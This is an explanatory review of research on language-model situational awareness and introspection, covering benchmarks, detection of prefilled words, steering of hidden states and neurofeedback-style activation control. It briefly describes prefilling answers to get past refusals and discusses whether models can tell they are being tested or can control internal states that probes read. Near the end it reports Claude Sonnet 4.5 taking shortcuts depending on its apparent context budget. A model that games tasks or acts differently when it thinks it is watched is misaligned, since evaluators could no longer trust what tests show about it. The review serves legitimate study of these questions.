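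The visible conversation was the same both times, so the model's judgment must have depended on its hidden states. Researchers treat this ability as part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its current circumstances. A model with good situational awareness can recognize that it is a language model and tell whether someone is testing it. It can also identify some properties of its own output, such as how many tokens a text takes, what it would write next, and which words in a conversation it chose.

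### "Apple" 70% of the time

In 2024, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which has over 12,000 questions in 16 tasks. In three of the tasks, a model has to count tokens, predict its own next token, or produce words with specified probabilities.

Suppose the last of these tasks asks a model to answer "apple" 70% of the time and "river" 30% of the time. The model writes only one word, so it has to give "apple" a probability of 0.7 and "river" a probability of 0.3, and the software that picks tokens then chooses between them. A model that settles on "apple" because it is the likelier word gives it a probability close to 1 and fails. Imitating human writing doesn't help much, because a text shows which word its author chose but not the odds of choosing it.

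Counting tokens also requires knowledge of the particular model, because models differ in how they split the same word.

According to Lindsey's summary of the 2024 results, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and several other models predicted their own outputs fairly well. But in another task, every model did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules it would follow.

Recent scores cover a different part of the dataset. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness*, a page that tracks models' results, lists 85% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, up from 67% for Claude 3 Opus. To save computation, the page uses only five multiple-choice tasks, none of which involves the model's own output. In one task, the model reads a text and chooses whether it would most likely have seen that text in training, in testing or in use.

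According to Inspect Evals' *SAD*, the documentation for a public version of these five tasks, models rank in much the same order on the subset as on the full dataset. So newer models are probably better at the output tasks too, but the scores don't show by how much. Results vary a lot even within the subset. Claude 3 Opus got 95% on one set of factual questions but 47% on the question about where a text came from.

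*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness the most contested of any property it reviews. SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the dataset may partly measure general knowledge. A model could also be repeating statements about language models from its training text.

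One test of self-knowledge is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder et al. (2025), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's. The first model did better, though only on simple tasks. Song and colleagues later objected that models are generally good at predicting similar models, and every model is most similar to itself. Their tests found no advantage beyond what this similarity would explain.

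### "Did you mean to say that?"

Users of some services can write the first words of a model's answer, often to get a response that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Developers train models to resist this, and that training may teach the models to recognize which words are not their own.

A model could detect an inserted word by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said, or by looking back at the prediction stored in its earlier hidden states. Lindsey's experiment tests for the second method by altering those states. Over 50 random pairs of sentences and words, adding the direction for the inserted word made Opus 4.1 call that word an accident much less often. Adding a direction for some other word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the right direction later, when the model was asked about the word.

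The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other Claude models. In Opus 4.1, it was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle, while the model's other introspective abilities depended mostly on a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that these abilities rely on several separate mechanisms.

The result doesn't prove that the model stored an intention. Adding a direction for bread at the sentence's tokens may make the sentence seem partly about bread, and a model that worked out its likely answer afresh would then also find "bread" reasonable. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which shows that the words were intact, but their meaning could still have changed. Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiments with inserted openings likewise suggested that Llama-3.1-70B made its check only when giving its verdict.

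Lindsey's simplest explanation is a mechanism that compares each new token with the model's earlier prediction. Information about whether the last token was unexpected helps a model predict the next one, so ordinary training could produce such a mechanism without any broader self-knowledge.

A related experiment suggests how unreliable these abilities are. Lindsey told models that a researcher might insert a "thought" into their hidden states and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found no false alarms. They attribute the ability mainly to the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

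Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could often detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify it, and tended to name common, concrete things instead. Some of Lindsey's results fit this. When Lindsey inserted random directions, which needed to be stronger to have any effect, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials and named things such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". A model could therefore detect that a word is not its own without knowing what it would otherwise have written.

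### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their hidden states on request. Lindsey told the model to copy a sentence exactly while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and then measured how closely the hidden states matched the direction for that word.

Every Claude model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the direct instruction. When told not to think about the word, most models still represented it slightly more strongly than unrelated words, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In Opus 4.1, the representation of the word faded by the final layer, where it could have affected the output.

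*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version of this test on 25 open models. All could strengthen a concept on request, and most could lower it to about its level with no instruction. Nearly all could also follow a scale, representing the concept more strongly at "intensity 3 out of 4" than at 2. They could not restrict the concept to one layer.

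Kowalski and colleagues also asked models to think about the concept only at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the sentence. All three instructions worked, and the instruction for the end worked best. To follow them, a model has to use its position in the sentence, which it can find by comparing what it has copied so far with the original in the prompt. In few other tests does a model use its progress through a text to control something other than the text.

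Size and general ability did not predict the results. On an overall scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.059 and 0.538, with Llama-3.1-8B at the top and several of the newest models near the bottom. Two versions of the Olmo model scored between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training and about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of their training explicitly taught this skill.

Holding a concept in this way also seems to interfere little with a model's other work. Gemma 3 27B kept the requested concept active while factorising polynomials, though less clearly on the hardest ones, where its accuracy fell to 11%. The instruction to hold the concept did not lower its accuracy at any level of difficulty.

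The simplest objection is that the prompt contains the word "aquariums", and attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones anyway. An instruction to think about a word could just mark that word as worth more attention. Lindsey suggests that models developed this mechanism to follow instructions to talk about a topic. This mechanism would give a model some control over its hidden states without monitoring them.

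### Feedback from the hidden states

In a neurofeedback experiment, a person sees a signal computed from their own brain activity, such as a circle that grows and shrinks, and tries to change it. People can learn to do this without knowing what the signal measures.

Li and Xiong adapted the method to language models in May 2025. They chose a direction in a model's hidden states, for example one that separates descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. They then showed the model up to 256 sentences, each labelled 1 or 0 according to how far the model's hidden states for that sentence extended along the direction. They asked the model to label a new sentence or to write one that matched a given label.

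The models got better at both tasks with more examples. They did best with directions that had a clear meaning, such as morality, but could also learn some without a clear meaning. Li and Xiong conclude that models can report and control part of their internal activity.

One of the paper's results fits poorly with this conclusion. If the control is deliberate, a prompt designed to shift a particular direction should move it more than prompts designed for other directions do. For some of the directions along which the hidden states vary most, such a prompt usually moved its target less.

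*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, September 2026) offered a simpler explanation. If sentences about helping people are labelled 1 and sentences about harming them are labelled 0, anyone can see the pattern. The model only has to write another sentence about helping people, and the sentence's meaning will shift its hidden states. A person with no access to the model could succeed in the same way.

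In another version of the experiment, Li and Xiong also told the model to match a label but replaced its answer with a fixed sentence, and the hidden states still shifted. Aoki and colleagues argue that the model may have been preparing to write a kind sentence, and that traces of this preparation remained in the hidden states at the fixed words. This is plausible because hidden states often hold information about text the model is about to write.

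Aoki and colleagues therefore tested whether models can control something the conversation does not reveal. They told each model to repeat one sentence at every turn and to maximise a score, without explaining the score. A probe read the hidden states and estimated, for example, how positive the sentence was. If the estimate was 60%, the model received a score of 60 in one condition and 40 in another, which rewarded negativity. In a third condition, the scores were random.

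After 50 turns, the hidden states should have become more positive in the first condition and more negative in the second. On the sentiment test, the states generally became more positive in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. Aoki and colleagues made 120 comparisons across four models, three subjects and five layers, using both the probe and the model's own description of the sentence. In 45 of them, the first two conditions differed significantly in the expected direction, but the differences were small and varied between models. They conclude that the models show no reliable control.

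Chance alone would produce far fewer than 45 significant results, but the cause need not have been control. Of these results, 24 came from the sentiment test, where a good score could itself make the hidden states more positive. If the positivity estimate drifted upwards, scores would rise in the first condition and fall in the second, widening the gap between the conditions even if the model never inferred what the score measured.

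### Ten models and a fixed sentence

In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tested both explanations in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They used 42 scores, most of them based on properties of the hidden states with no obvious meaning, such as how sharply the states change direction from one token to the next. This makes it harder to guess what a score measures, and a simple reaction to good news is less likely to affect the score.

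In the first experiment, each of five models wrote a new sentence at every turn and tried to raise or lower the sentence's score. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where ordinary sentences span about 100. The other three models had moved theirs by no more than one point.

Baldelli and colleagues then had each model write sentences to move the other models' scores. For example, Gemma-4-31B wrote a sentence, and the software computed a score from Qwen3.5-27B's hidden states for that sentence and showed Gemma-4-31B the result. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B moved the other models' scores about as much as their own. The weaker writers couldn't move any model's scores, including those of the two successful models. The results therefore depended on which model wrote the sentences, and models had no measurable advantage with their own hidden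 states.

In the second experiment, the software inserted the same sentence as the model's answer at each of 30 turns, so the model wrote nothing at all. These are the gaps between sessions in which a model had to raise the score and sessions in which it had to lower it:

| Model | Gap after 30 turns, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4 |
| Each of the seven others | Within 0.2 of zero |

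The three positive results are statistically significant but very small. A gap of 1.8 corresponds to about 0.9 points in each direction, compared with 11 for the same model when it could choose its words. Gemma-4-31B had the largest effect of all in the other experiment but the smallest of the three in this one, which suggests the two experiments measure different abilities. Explaining how the score worked did not change the results for the two Qwen models.

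Baldelli and colleagues subtracted the changes that occurred with random scores, but random scores might affect a model differently when it is trying to raise a number than when it is trying to lower one. All ten models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

### Why the words have to stay the same

A model computes its hidden states from text, so the easiest way for it to change them is to write different text. If the model can choose its words, a change in its hidden states may show only that it chose them well. If the words are fixed, any change has to come from how the model processes them.

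Fixing the words is not quite enough, though, because the hidden states at a sentence also depend on everything before it. The instruction to think about aquariums changes them strongly even though the copied sentence is always the same. The tests differ in both respects:

| Task | Can the model choose the words? | Does the prompt reveal what to change? | Effect on the hidden states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
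| Write a sentence to match labelled examples | Yes | Yes, through the examples | Clear |
| Write new sentences to change a score | Yes | Partly, through earlier scores | Large in some models |
| Copy a sentence while thinking of a given word | No | Yes, by name | Clear |
| Repeat one sentence to change an unexplained score | No | No | Small and inconsistent |

The effect is clear when the model can choose suitable words or when the prompt names the target, and nearly disappears otherwise. Models can evidently adjust their hidden states to match something they have read, but there is little evidence that they can find and adjust an internal quantity when given only a score.

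A model could control the length and format of its output well without any special access to its own hidden states. When it has to write 50 words, for example, the prompt gives the target, and the model controls the length by choosing words.

### A count that the model doesn't report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's internal activity that it can put into words. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the hidden states that makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to write that token now or later. They could then use these directions to list the words that a hidden state made the model more likely to write, and to swap one word for another in that state.

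They applied this to the character count that Claude models use to break lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of a fixed width and set it three tasks:

| Task | Do number words appear in the hidden states? | Answer | After swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the passage | No | Breaks the line in about the right place | No change |
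| State the character count | Yes | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the count | Yes | "F" | "S" |

The model did all three tasks correctly almost every time across eleven passages. When it only had to continue the text, it used the count without representing it as a number word. When it had to state the count or reason about it, it produced a version it could put into words, and the swap affected only that version.

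The method is approximate and finds only concepts that a single token can name, so it could miss another form of the count that the model can report. But the swap is a direct test, and it changed what the model reported but not where the model broke the line.

A fluent speaker often puts a verb in the past tense without thinking "past tense", but can name the tense when asked. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found that the word "past" was absent from the model's reportable activity while it continued a story in the past tense, but appeared once they asked when the story took place.

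Models can hold some information about their progress in a form they could report, even when they aren't asked about it directly. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and "introspect deeply", the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in its hidden states, although neither was in the prompt or the answer. This is one example, and the request to introspect may have made those words more likely to appear.

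A model that can't correctly state the length of its output may therefore still track it. Asking the model is a poor way to find out whether it does, especially since some models repeat the length the user requested.

### Results under another budget

A model's behavior can also depend on what it knows about its circumstances. In a case of "context anxiety," Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped taking shortcuts when its context window merely appeared larger. A test with a small window would have made the model look careless, and a large window might have hidden the shortcuts.

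The ranking of two models can even reverse when the token limit changes, as it did when Zavidnyi and colleagues compared a model trained under a token cap with the original. Anyone who tested the two models only at the cap would have drawn the wrong conclusion about higher limits. Good behaviour under one token limit is therefore limited evidence about behaviour under another.

These two cases probably have different causes. Sonnet 4.5 responded to information about its available space, whereas the trained model may just have acquired a habit of writing short answers. Testers could distinguish these causes by varying the stated budget while keeping the real limit fixed, and then doing the reverse. A model's answers should change with the stated budget if it is using that information, but should stay short regardless of the prompt if brevity is a habit.
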